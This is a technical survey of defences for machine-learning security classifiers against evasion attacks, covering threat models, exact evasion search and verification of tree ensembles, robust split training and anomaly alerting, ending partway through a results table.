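# Robust decision trees and anomaly alerts as defences for security classifiers

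## Security classifiers and the attackers they face

A security classifier is a machine-learning model that labels files, messages, accounts or network traffic as malicious or benign. Antivirus products, spam filters, intrusion detection systems and bot-management services all contain such models. Unlike most machine-learning models, they face opponents, such as malware writers, who have good reason to alter whatever the model blocks until it gets through. Altering a malicious input in this way at test time, after the model has been trained and deployed, is called an evasion attack. Evasion attacks are older than deep learning, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces demonstrations against the linear models in spam filters back to 2004.

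Much of the work on defence takes one of two approaches. The first builds the classifier from decision trees, and trains or constrains them so that attackers can't evade detection by making small changes to an input. The second adds a detector that raises an alert when an input looks unusual.

### From an attachment to a verdict

A PDF is a graph of objects containing keywords that specify what each object does, such as display text, run JavaScript or open an embedded file. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2018), a survey of PDF malware detectors, points out that no single keyword determines whether a file is malicious, because benign documents use the same ones. A mail gateway that checks PDF attachments can instead parse each file, convert what it finds into a fixed-length list of numbers, called features, and pass the list to a classifier. Some features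 count keywords or pages, and others describe metadata. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of 3.2 million files, reduces each PDF to 696 numbers, including its size, its entropy (roughly, how random its bytes look) and the presence of telltale strings.

Training also needs examples with known answers, called labels. Joyce and colleagues took theirs from the roughly 70 antivirus products that scan files on the VirusTotal service. They counted a file as benign if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared, and as malicious if at least five products without business ties to one another flagged it. They discarded the rest. Labels in this field are therefore usually based on votes among older detectors, with some hindsight.

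The training algorithm uses the labelled examples to produce a function f that gives each feature list x a malice score f(x). The gateway blocks the file if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also blocks more harmless invoices. A gateway that handles 200,000 harmless PDFs a day will block 2,000 of them at a false positive rate of 1%, and 200 at 0.1%. Joyce and colleagues say that many malware-detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%. Researchers often choose the false positive rate first, then set the threshold to match. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, a study of network intrusion detectors, Zaro (2026) sets each model's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on benign traffic kept out of training, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%.

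Commercial malware detectors seldom rely on one model. Vendors keep their designs secret, but Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, infer a common layout from public documents. The detector first checks a file against signatures, which are byte patterns of known malware, in hundredths of a second. A machine-learning model then examines the file without running it, in fractions of a second. Finally, a sandbox, which is an isolated machine, runs the program and watches it, often for several seconds. Files that the model scores below a lower threshold are classed as benign and those above an upper threshold as malicious, so only files in between go to the sandbox. An attacker who gets a malicious file's score below the lower threshold therefore avoids the sandbox too.

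### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of splits, each of which compares one feature with a threshold. Suppose a small tree for the gateway first tests whether a PDF contains any JavaScript keyword. Files with no such keyword end in a leaf (an end point of the tree) with a score of 0.05. The rest go to a second split, which tests whether the document has fewer than three pages. Those that do end in a leaf with a score of 0.90, and longer ones end in a leaf with a score of 0.30. A one-page PDF with two JavaScript keywords therefore scores 0.90, and the gateway blocks it if the blocking threshold is 0.5. The score changes only when a file moves to a different leaf, so adding a third page to a two-page PDF with JavaScript lowers its score from 0.90 to 0.30, but adding hundreds more has no further effect.

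A single tree is a crude classifier, so practitioners combine many into a tree ensemble. A random forest trains each tree separately on a random sample of the data, then combines their outputs by averaging or voting. The forest in *Malware Detection Through Memory Analysis* (2026) has 100 trees, so if 70 of them vote "malicious", the score is 0.70.

Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another, and fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left. If f_m is the ensemble after m trees, then

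f_m(x) = f_{m−1}(x) + η · h_m(x),

where h_m is the new tree and η is a small number that keeps any one tree from counting too much. Under the usual loss function for two classes, the error on a file is its label minus the predicted probability of malice. A malicious file (label 1) with a prediction of 0.6 gives the next tree a target of 0.4, and a benign file (label 0) with a prediction of 0.1 gives it −0.1. The final score is the sum of all the tree outputs, as *Leveraging Machine Learning for Botnet Attack Detection in Edge-Computing Assisted IoT Networks* (2025) writes it for LightGBM, which with XGBoost is among the most widely used boosting programs.

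*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) gives a single formal description that covers both forests and boosted trees. An input follows one path to one leaf in each tree, and the verdict depends on whether the sum of the leaf values exceeds a threshold, commonly zero. The benchmark classifier of *EMBER2024* comes from 500 rounds of boosting with 64 leaves per tree. That allows as many as 31,500 splits, too many for anyone to tell by inspection which small change to an input would flip the verdict. Showing that no such change exists requires verification, a mathematical proof about the model.

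Decision trees remain common in security, although neural networks now dominate work on images and language. In November 2026 Zaro still called tree ensembles "the strongest and most widely used option" for tables of network-flow features. Most security data comes in tables like these, which mix counts, sizes and yes-or-no flags, and a tree can split on each kind of value without converting it first. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026) chooses boosted trees partly because they are fast enough for live use. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, add that analysts decide which alerts to pursue using feature-by-feature explanations of a model's output, which a specialised method can compute exactly for trees. Most of the ten PDF detectors from 2008 to 2016 that Maiorca and colleagues surveyed already used trees.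 In 2018 an untuned boosted-tree model (LightGBM), released with the first *EMBER* (2018) dataset, outperformed recently published deep learning that worked from raw files.

Many attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, the slope of the score. A tree's score has no slope between splits, so *SHIELD-IDS* (2026) describes boosted trees as "structurally opaque to gradient-based adversaries". This property can mislead a defender, because an attacker can search across the splits directly without a gradient.

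### What the attacker may change

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The most important attacker goal here is to get a malicious input classified as benign. Some attackers instead try to overwhelm defenders with false alarms, which becomes a concern once a defence depends on people reading alerts. Poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data, is a separate problem.

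Defenders usually model an attacker's limits as a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change to an input that they assume the attacker can make. The size of a change depends on how distance is measured. Suppose an attacker changes three rescaled features of a file by 0.3, 0 and −0.4. The common distance measures give four different sizes for this change.

| Measure | How to compute it | Size of the change | What a limit on it allows |
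|---|---|---|---|
| L0, number of features changed | count the non-zero entries | 2 | a few features moved by any amount |
| L1, total change | add up the absolute changes | 0.7 | a fixed sum to spend across features |
| L2, straight-line distance | square root of the sum of squares | 0.5 | small changes spread over several features |
| L∞, largest change | take the biggest absolute change | 0.4 | every feature moved, none of them far |

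Kantchelian and colleagues treat the distance as the attacker's penalty for changing the original input, and allow the penalty to differ between features. The choice of distance measure matters because any change to yes-or-no features has an L∞ size of 1, so a limit in that measure allows either no changes or any number of them.

A value of ε is also hard to interpret without knowing its scale. Rajhans and Khawarev use values up to 0.3 standard deviations of each feature. Zaro uses a logarithmic scale, on which a budget of 0.2 lets the attacker roughly double a typical feature and 0.5 lets them multiply it by about five. Zaro treats the larger budget as a stress test rather than a realistic attack. Zaro also restricts the attacker to 42 of the 82 traffic features, reasoning that attackers control what their own machines send and when, but not how the victim's machine responds.

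Given a distance measure and a budget ε, robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the worst change within the budget. The model succeeds on an input x with label y only if it returns y for every x′ within distance ε of x. One wrong answer anywhere in that region counts as a failure, even if an attacker would be unlikely to find it. *SHIELD-IDS* describes the same imbalance, in which the defender must be robust everywhere because the attacker needs only one weak region.

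Measuring this exactly is hard, so many papers report accuracy under particular attacks instead. That accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because a stronger attack might find a change that the weaker ones missed. Security researchers also often count only malicious inputs, since people who send harmless ones are not trying to evade detection.

### What the attacker knows

NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its structure and training data. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be scores or just labels. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge and may, for example, know which features the model uses but not the trained model itself.

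Researchers disagree about how much knowledge a test should grant the attacker. In *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning*, Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues (2019) called the all-knowing attacker unrealistic in this field. They argued that detectors sit behind several layers of protection, and that someone who has broken through those layers and can modify the detector no longer needs to evade it. Kantchelian and colleagues set no limit on the attacker's information because they wanted a worst-case guarantee about the model. These positions answer different questions, but the worst case is the safer test of a defence, because NIST notes that the field has a history of defences that passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attackers.

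A detector's secrecy also weakens as attackers probe it. In *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence*, a product announcement from the network company Cloudflare, Pope writes that a fixed detector gives automated probes a clear yes or no, and that enough probes teach an attacker where its boundaries are. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells a constantly retrained model as the remedy, but researchers have shown something similar on a mail product. NIST records that they evaded Proofpoint's email protection by training a model to imitate it and using what they learned against the real system. Actual criminals may use simpler methods. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 evasive ones, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without running any optimisation.

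An adaptive attacker knows the whole defence, including any alerting stage, and tries to evade all of it at once. NIST treats this as part of white-box knowledge, but it deserves its own name because testers can easily leave it out. Suppose the gateway adds a second model that flags odd-looking files. An attack designed against the classifier alone may well produce odd files, which would make the new model look effective. An adaptive attacker would instead search for one file that scores below both thresholds.

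### Numbers and real files

An attacker has to send a file, although this report has so far treated the attack as a change to a list of numbers. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of real objects the problem space and the set of number lists the feature space. Feature extraction maps objects to number lists, and for software it generally can't be reversed. Two different files can share the same features, and some lists of numbers correspond to no working file.

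Pierazzi and colleagues require four things of a real attack. The attacker must have the means to make the change, and the altered object must still do its job, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive processing unrelated to machine learning, such as the removal of unused code. Changing some features of a real file also changes others, which they call side-effect features.

Adding objects to a PDF is fairly easy because the format allows updates at the end of a file, but removing an embedded object without corrupting the file is difficult, according to *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017). A budget that lets each keyword count rise or fall by the same amount therefore misrepresents the attacker, because it allows removals that would break the file and forbids large additions that take almost no effort.

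### Learning only what is normal

A classifier learns a boundary between malicious and benign examples, whereas an anomaly detector learns only what is normal. The detector builds a model of ordinary files or traffic and gives each new input an anomaly score, which measures how far the input lies from that model. If the score exceeds an alert threshold, the system flags the input for review or withholds a verdict. Since the detector never needs an example of an attack, it can in principle catch new kinds of attack. However, Liu, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) note in *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* that it can produce more false positives when benign behaviour changes over time. Being unusual is also different from being malicious, since a new accounting program may produce PDFs unlike any the gateway has handled, and a careful attacker may produce one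 that looks entirely ordinary.

### Four views of what to do

One approach is robust training, which picks splits for the decision tree that still separate malicious from benign files after an attacker has made the worst changes allowed by an assumed budget. Ordinary training considers only the files as they are. Whether robust training helps in practice depends on how closely the budget matches what attackers really do.

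Another approach starts from which changes are easy for an attacker to make. If adding objects to a PDF is easy and removing them is hard, the defender can build a monotone classifier, whose malice score never falls when a chosen feature rises, so that padding a file with extra objects cannot lower its score. This requires accurate knowledge of the file format. It may also reduce accuracy on ordinary malware, because some of the features an attacker can manipulate are informative.

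A third approach is to leave the classifier unchanged and raise alerts on unusual inputs. This is practical because alerting can be added to a model already in use. It works only if evasive inputs still look unusual when attackers know about the alerts, and if someone has time to read the alerts.

Sceptics distrust defences that rely on detection. NIST cites work showing that detecting adversarial inputs is as hard as building a classifier that withstands them. If that holds for malware and network traffic, an alerting stage that stops adaptive attackers is no easier to build than a robust classifier, and the effort should go into the classifier itself.

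## How small a change fools a tree ensemble, and how to prove that none does

To measure robust accuracy, a tester has to know whether any change within the budget alters the verdict on each input. One way to find out is to look for the smallest change that does. Kantchelian and colleagues call this the optimal evasion problem. Given a classifier c, an input x and a distance measure d, the task is to

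minimise d(x, x′) over all inputs x′ with c(x′) ≠ c(x).

The answer is a distance for each input, and the larger it is, the more an attacker must change to disguise that input.

Suppose an ensemble has three trees with one split each. The first votes +1 if x₁ is above 0.5, the second if x₁ is above 0.6, and the third if x₂ is above 0.3. Otherwise each votes −1, and a positive sum means malicious. The input (0.65, 0.35) gets three votes of +1, so an attacker has to flip two of them. Lowering both features by 0.05 flips the second and third votes. Lowering x₁ alone by 0.15 flips the first and second.

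| Change | Features changed (L0) | Total change (L1) | Straight-line distance (L2) | Largest change (L∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features by 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| x₁ alone by 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Changing x₁ alone is the smaller change if distance is the number of features changed, but changing both features is smaller by the other three measures. A claim about the "smallest" evasion therefore means little without a stated distance measure.

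### Why the search is hard

The example is easy to solve by hand because its three thresholds cut the feature space into only six regions. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of trees. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that no efficient method can solve the problem for every ensemble unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. Given a list of clauses, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means a proposed answer is quick to check, but a fast general method for finding one would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

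The proof turns any such list into a tree ensemble. Each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 stands for "true". Each clause becomes a tree that tests its three variables in turn. The clause is false at exactly one leaf of that tree, which has the value −m, where m is the number of clauses. Every other leaf has the value 1. An input that satisfies every clause scores m, and an input that violates at least one scores at most −m + (m − 1) = −1. A positive score is therefore possible only if some assignment satisfies the whole list, so a fast way to find positive inputs would also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

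Finding any input with the other label, however far away, is already NP-complete, so this argument doesn't depend on the distance measure. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, note that ruling out evasion stays NP-complete even when every tree has a single split, as in the example above.

However, these are worst-case results, and an ensemble trained on real data may be much easier to search than one that encodes a logic puzzle. The difficulty also affects defenders more than attackers, who need to find only one change that fools the ensemble.

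### An exact search

Kantchelian and colleagues solve the problem exactly by writing it as a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. General-purpose solvers split the program into cases and discard those that cannot contain the best answer.

The program has two main kinds of variable. A predicate variable p is 1 if the altered input passes a particular test, such as "x₁ is below 0.6", and 0 if it fails. A leaf variable l is 1 if the altered input ends in a particular leaf, and 0 otherwise. Four sets of constraints tie them together:

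- Tests on the same feature must agree. A value below 0.5 is also below 0.6, so for thresholds in rising order, p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_K.
- Each tree has exactly one active leaf, so its leaf variables add up to 1.
- The active leaf must match the tests on the path to it. At the top of a tree, p equals the sum of the leaf variables on the "true" side. Lower down, inequalities do the same job, since the input may never reach those splits.
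- The verdict must change. If v is the value of a leaf, the sum of v · l over all leaves must fall on the other side of the threshold.

The program can encode distance because a tree ensemble's output depends only on which interval between thresholds each feature lies in. The smallest change that moves a feature into an interval takes it to the nearest edge, so each interval is a fixed distance from the feature's original value. For L∞, the program adds a variable b that must be at least as large as the change to any feature, and minimises b.

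In the three-tree example, let p₁ be 1 if x₁ is at most 0.5, p₂ be 1 if x₁ is at most 0.6, and q be 1 if x₂ is at most 0.3. The constraints are p₁ ≤ p₂ and, because at least two trees must vote −1, p₁ + p₂ + q ≥ 2. The L0 distance is p₂ + q, and the L1 distance is 0.10p₁ + 0.05p₂ + 0.05q. Setting only p₂ and q to 1 gives the minimum L1 distance of 0.10, while setting only p₁ and p₂ to 1 gives the minimum L0 distance of 1.

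The program can also include some facts about the file format. For example, if a file must have exactly one of several yes-or-no properties, one more equation rules out combinations that no real file could have. This partly closes the gap between feature space and problem space, but only for dependencies that someone has identified and can write in linear form.

Exact solving can be slow, so the same paper also gives a faster approximate search for the L0 measure. The search repeatedly changes the single feature that moves the score most, until the label flips. The resulting change does evade the classifier, but a smaller one might also work.

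### How brittle ordinary trees are

In 2015, Kantchelian and colleagues used these methods to compare tree ensembles with other classifiers at telling handwritten 2s from 6s. They trained seven models on 11,876 images, including a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees, a random forest of 80 trees, a neural network and a support vector machine (a classifier that can draw curved boundaries). The two tree ensembles were about as accurate as the best of the others, with errors of 0.25% and 0.20%. The researchers then took 100 test images that every model classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to each image that would fool each model.

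The tree ensembles were the most brittle models by all four distance measures, and negligible L1 or L2 changes could fool them. The support vector machine appeared the hardest to fool.

The comparison somewhat favours the neural network and the support vector machine, because the researchers could attack those two only with approximate searches, which may have missed smaller changes. But an ensemble of linear classifiers, for which they could find the smallest change exactly, was about as robust as the neural network and clearly more robust than the trees. A greater limitation is that the data were images, whose pixels can vary independently, unlike most features of a file.

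### Verification is the same problem

If the nearest input with a different label lies at distance r from x, then no change smaller than r can alter the verdict. Solving the optimal evasion problem therefore also verifies the classifier on x for every budget below r. In the three-tree example, the L∞ distance is 0.05, so the verdict on (0.65, 0.35) is safe at a budget of 0.04 but not at 0.06. To check a single budget ε, a verifier can add the constraint d(x, x′) ≤ ε and test whether the program still has a solution. If it has none, no change within that budget can alter the verdict.

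Calzavara and colleagues distinguish stability from robustness. A classifier is stable on an input x if no allowed change to x alters its prediction, and robust if that prediction is also correct. The distinction matters because a model that labels every file benign is stable on all of them, including the malware it misses.

Some faster verifiers are incomplete, which means their proofs of safety are reliable but they sometimes report a possible attack where none exists. When an exact verifier runs out of time on some inputs, researchers can report robust accuracy as a range, counting the unresolved inputs as failures for the lower end and as successes for the upper end.

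Verification often runs out of time. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the dataset, and finds that time grows exponentially with model size. Random forests took about ten times as long to verify as boosted trees, although differences in depth and number of trees may explain part of that. Models that resist attack can be especially slow to verify. When Kantchelian and colleagues added evasive inputs while training their boosted trees, a method they call adversarial boosting, their solver had not finished after a day.

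### Ensembles designed for verification

A single tree is easy to verify. Each leaf covers a box in feature space, so a program can visit every leaf, measure how far x lies from each box with the wrong label, and compare the smallest distance with the budget.

The difficulty comes from interactions between trees. Suppose x₁ is 0.55 in the three-tree example and the budget is 0.06, so an attacker can move it anywhere from 0.49 to 0.61. Lowering it turns the first tree's vote from +1 to −1, and raising it turns the second tree's vote from −1 to +1. The attacker can make either change but not both at once, so a verifier can't check the trees separately and add up the results.

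Calzavara and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting the model. They call an ensemble large-spread for a budget k if the thresholds that different trees apply to the same feature are always more than 2k apart. A feature that can move by k in either direction covers a range of width 2k, so it can cross a threshold in only one tree. Attacks on different trees must therefore change different features and can't interfere. The three-tree example is not large-spread at a budget of 0.06, because its thresholds for x₁ are 0.1 apart and would need to be more than 0.12 apart. It is large-spread at 0.04, where they need to be more than 0.08 apart.

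To verify a large-spread ensemble that decides by majority vote, the program first finds, for each tree, the smallest change that makes it vote wrongly. With m trees, where m is odd, an attacker needs (m + 1)/2 wrong votes, so the program combines the (m + 1)/2 smallest changes. It adds their sizes for L0 or L1, takes the largest for L∞, or takes the square root of the sum of their squares for L2. If the result exceeds the attacker's budget, the verdict is safe. The running time grows in proportion to N + m log m, where N is the total number of nodes. This is polynomial, whereas known exact methods for ordinary ensembles can take exponential time.

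Ordinary training doesn't produce such ensembles. In the forests the researchers examined, any two trees broke the rule, apparently because the trees shared the same important features and thresholds. The researchers' training algorithm starts with a larger forest than it needs and selects trees that conflict as little as possible. It then moves conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts, and drops a tree if the conflicts remain.

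Moving thresholds makes an ensemble easier to verify, but not necessarily more robust on a given input. If the algorithm moved the two x₁ thresholds in the example by 0.06 each, to 0.44 and 0.66, the ensemble would satisfy the rule at a budget of 0.06. But (0.65, 0.35) would then get only two votes of +1, and lowering x₂ by 0.05 would flip the verdict.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to boosted trees, which add scores instead of counting votes. An attacker has to weigh how much each reachable leaf shifts the total score against the size of the change needed to reach it. Under L∞, the attacker can change every feature by the full budget at once, so the verifier picks the most damaging reachable leaf in each tree and adds up the effects. This takes time proportional to the size of the ensemble. Under L0, L1 or L2, all the changes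 share one budget. Choosing among them is like packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit, and the researchers proved that verification remains NP-hard. Their algorithm for these measures is still fast when the budget is a small whole number, such as three features.

The table compares ordinary and large-spread ensembles at selected L∞ budgets. The forests have 101 trees with a maximum depth of six.

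| Data and model | Budget | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: large-spread | Robust accuracy: ordinary | Robust accuracy: large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, forest (2023) | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62–0.72 | 0.94 |
| Malware, forest (2023) | 0.015 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Web spam, forest (2023) | 0.0006 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Web spam, boosted (2024) | 0.0006 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.71–0.97 | 0.97 |

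The forests did well on digits but lost a lot of accuracy on security data. On malware, accuracy fell by ten percentage points and robust accuracy rose by ten. On web spam, accuracy fell by nine points and robust accuracy rose by only one. A detector that misclassifies 12% of a balanced malware test set would be hard to use where false positive rates must stay below 0.1%.

Boosting removed the loss on web spam under L∞, but accuracy on that dataset still fell to 0.96 or 0.97 under L0 and L1. The 2024 experiments did not include the malware dataset, so they don't show whether boosting would remove the loss there too. The web-spam budgets were also tiny because models trained on that data are too fragile to be usable against larger budgets, as the 2023 paper explains.

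The time savings are clearer. On the digits, Calzavara and colleagues verified their large-spread forest in 129 seconds with 0.03 gigabytes of memory. SILVA, an existing tool, took 14,448 seconds and up to 64 gigabytes on an ordinary forest of the same size, and failed to resolve 190 inputs. Training took longer, up to about half an hour for the hardest web-spam model. With boosted trees, Calzavara and colleagues checked 500 web-spam inputs in 4 seconds at a budget of 0.0008, while SILVA took 2,142 seconds on an ordinary ensemble of the same size. The boosted digit models under L∞ showed no such advantage, as SILVA already verified those within a few seconds.

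### Inputs beyond the test set

Even exact robust accuracy describes only the inputs in the test set, and a deployed classifier will receive others. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a single tree and two nearly identical test sets of ten points each. The tree is 90% accurate on both, but its robust accuracy is 70% on one and 40% on the other, because more points in the second set happen to lie near a boundary.

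They proposed a stricter measure, resilience. A classifier is resilient on x if it is robust on x and stable on every input in a small neighbourhood around x. To verify this, their program analyses the trees without test data and maps regions where no allowed change can alter the verdict. It then checks whether the whole neighbourhood of x lies inside those regions. The map may leave out some safe areas but never includes an unsafe one. A classifier could also use the map to withhold a verdict on any input outside it.

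The two measures can differ widely. On a dataset of electric-motor readings, one tree of depth five had perfect accuracy and a robust accuracy of 0.933, but the program could prove resilience for only 39.9% of inputs. Many of the other inputs did have non-robust points nearby. When the researchers randomly shifted each test input within its neighbourhood 100 times and kept the least robust version, robust accuracy fell to 0.401. For most of the ensembles they tested, the gap between the two measures was much smaller.

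The method doesn't yet scale to the ensembles that security products use. Analysing 17 trees of depth three took about 16 minutes, and early trials on the full digit data were difficult. Resilience also covers only inputs close to known ones, so it offers no assurance about a new malware family that looks quite different.

Recent work searches the whole feature space instead. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) studies whether two inputs can differ only in a chosen set of features yet receive different labels. Much of this work is about fairness, where the chosen features might be race or age. A security team could choose the features that attackers control. Proving that no such pair exists would then rule out evasion through those features on every input. But a model that makes real use of a feature will usually fail this test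 for some pair of inputs. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for pairs that resemble real data, which are more likely to matter in practice.

In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count the sensitive regions of the feature space, because a single pair is little evidence of how widespread the problem is. In the three-tree example, changing x₂ alone can flip the verdict in two of the six regions, those where x₁ is above 0.5 but no higher than 0.6. Changing x₁ alone can flip it in all six. Their tool estimates such counts within a guaranteed margin of error, and they tested it on 3,194 problems with ensembles of 10 to 100 trees. However, the count weights all regions equally, including those where no real input falls.

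Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, look for a more specific fault. A glitch occurs when a model's output falls and then recovers, or rises and then drops back, as one feature increases slightly. They measure its size as the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the inputs where it starts and ends. In a malware detector, a glitch could be a narrow range of file sizes in which a malicious file passes as benign, although slightly smaller and larger versions are blocked.

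Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given size is NP-complete, even if no tree is deeper than four levels. The researchers adapted the program of Kantchelian and colleagues by using three copies of its variables, one for each point in the glitch. They found glitches in almost every model they tested, and in one model 98 of 99 features had at least one. They suspect that most arise where training data are scarce, but have not confirmed this. Glitches are usually rarer than ordinary robustness failures. For one model, the researchers found 258 robustness failures but only 34 glitches in the neighbourhoods of 2,200 test points. A classifier can't have a glitch in a feature it is monotone in, because its score never falls as that feature rises.

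## The case for training trees against the worst change

Supporters of robust training argue that an alerting stage is useful only because attackers can fool the classifier behind it, so a classifier that is correct everywhere within the budget doesn't need one. If no change within the budget can make the gateway classify a malicious PDF as benign, it doesn't matter how ordinary the altered PDF looks. The trained model also runs like any other tree ensemble, and a tester can measure its robust accuracy with the exact evasion program.

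Ordinary training doesn't produce such a classifier. Researchers first tried to fix this by changing the training data and later by changing how the algorithm chooses splits.

### Training on evasive examples

Kantchelian and colleagues made the first attempt, called adversarial boosting, on their task of telling handwritten 2s from 6s. Before building each new tree, their program searches for the altered copy of every training image that most damages the current model's score. It may change at most 28 of the 784 pixels, too few to make a 2 look like a 6 to a person. The program then trains the next tree on the originals and the altered copies, all with their correct labels, which doubles the size of the training set. Across 1,000 rounds, the model was trained on more than 11 million altered images.

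The researchers had to let the trees grow to six levels instead of four to keep the error rate acceptable. The hardened model misclassified 0.20% of test images, compared with 0.25% for the ordinary one. It was also harder to fool than the support vector machine that had led their comparison, when distance was measured by the number of pixels changed (L0). But by the other three measures, L1, L2 and L∞, it was easier to fool than the ordinary boosted model. The L0 gain is less certain than these losses because the solver couldn't finish on the hardened model. The researchers reported the smallest change it had found after an hour, and smaller ones may exist.

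Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, objected that the method had removed one weakness but introduced others. They suggested that this happens because boosting never revises the trees it has already built. Altered images from round 500 can affect only later trees. The earliest trees, which were trained on few attacks, stay in the ensemble and may be its weak point. Neural networks don't have this problem because each training step can update the whole network.

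*TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) makes the more general criticism that training on altered examples reduces the average error over the originals and a sample of attacks, but guarantees nothing about the worst attack. The sampled attacks also may not resemble those used against the model later.

### Choosing splits for the worst case

A tree-learning algorithm needs a way to score possible splits. A common score is Gini impurity, which measures how mixed a group of points is. If a share p of the group is malicious, its impurity is

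1 − p² − (1 − p)²,

which is 0 for a group of one kind and 0.5 for an even mixture. The algorithm averages the impurity on the two sides of a split, weighted by the number of points on each side, and prefers the split with the lowest result.

Suppose eight training files reach a node, and the algorithm is choosing a threshold for one feature, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The benign files have values of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.45, and the malicious ones have values of 0.55, 0.58, 0.80 and 0.90. Only the malicious files' values can change, by at most 0.1 in either direction.

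| Threshold | Situation | Files below it | Files above it | Weighted impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | No attack | 4 benign | 4 malicious | 0 |
| 0.50 | Worst case | 4 benign, 2 malicious | 2 malicious | 0.333 |
| 0.40 | No attack | 3 benign | 1 benign, 4 malicious | 0.2 |
| 0.40 | Worst case | 3 benign | 1 benign, 4 malicious | 0.2 |

A threshold of 0.50 separates the files perfectly when there is no attack. However, an attacker can move the malicious files at 0.55 and 0.58 below it, which leaves a group of six with an impurity of 1 − (4/6)² − (2/6)² = 0.444. The other two files are both malicious, so the weighted impurity is 6/8 × 0.444 = 0.333. With a threshold of 0.40, the attacker can't move any malicious file across, because even the nearest one can get no lower than 0.45. Between these two thresholds, an ordinary learner picks 0.50 and a robust learner picks 0.40. But the robust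 choice groups the benign file at 0.45 with the malicious ones, so the gateway would probably block it.

Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a general training method. Let S be the score of a split, where higher is better, and let j be the feature and η the threshold. Their algorithm looks for the split that solves

maximise over (j, η) [ minimum over D′ of S(j, η, D′) ],

where D′ is any version of the node's training points in which each point has moved by at most ε in each feature. The inner minimum is the attacker's best reply to a split, and the outer maximum is the learner's best choice given that reply. In their illustration, one split classifies eight of ten points correctly but lies so close to them that small moves could make it wrong about all ten. Another split gets only seven right, but keeps all seven whatever the attacker does.

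A split tests a single feature, so a point can cross the threshold only if its value for that feature is within ε of it. Chen and colleagues call the set of such points the ambiguity set. Their method lets benign points move too, so in the example the ambiguity set for a threshold of 0.50 contains the files at 0.45, 0.55 and 0.58. Each could land on either side, which gives 2³ = 8 arrangements. A set of 30 points would give about a billion, and the algorithm would have to search them again for every feature and every candidate threshold. Finding the worst arrangement is NP-hard in general.

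The researchers therefore approximate it. For single trees that use information gain, another measure of purity, they proved that the attacker lowers a split's score by bringing the left side's share of all benign points closer to its share of all malicious points. Their program looks for the arrangement that makes those shares as close to equal as possible.

For boosted trees, where S measures how much the split reduces the ensemble's loss, the program checks only four arrangements of the ambiguity set: all points stay in place, all move to the left, all move to the right, or all swap sides. It then takes the worst score. In the example, with impurity as the score and benign files allowed to move, the four arrangements score 0, 0.333, 0.2 and 0.467. The last is also the worst of all eight possible arrangements, so the shortcut gives the correct answer here, though this is not guaranteed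 in general. The check takes constant time per threshold, and Chen and colleagues added it to XGBoost by changing only the part that scores splits.

They compared ordinary and robust boosted trees on eleven datasets, using the same number of trees for both. For inputs a model classified correctly, they measured the average L∞ distance an attack had to move them before the model misclassified them. The table gives six of the results. "Exact" means the distance comes from the program of Kantchelian and colleagues, which was too slow for the larger datasets and could handle only two classes.

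| Data | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: robust | Distance: ordinary | Distance: robust | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 or 6 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.064 | 0.315 | exact |
| Digits, all ten | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.072 | 0.373 | approximate |
| Clothing images | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.049 | 0.156 | approximate |
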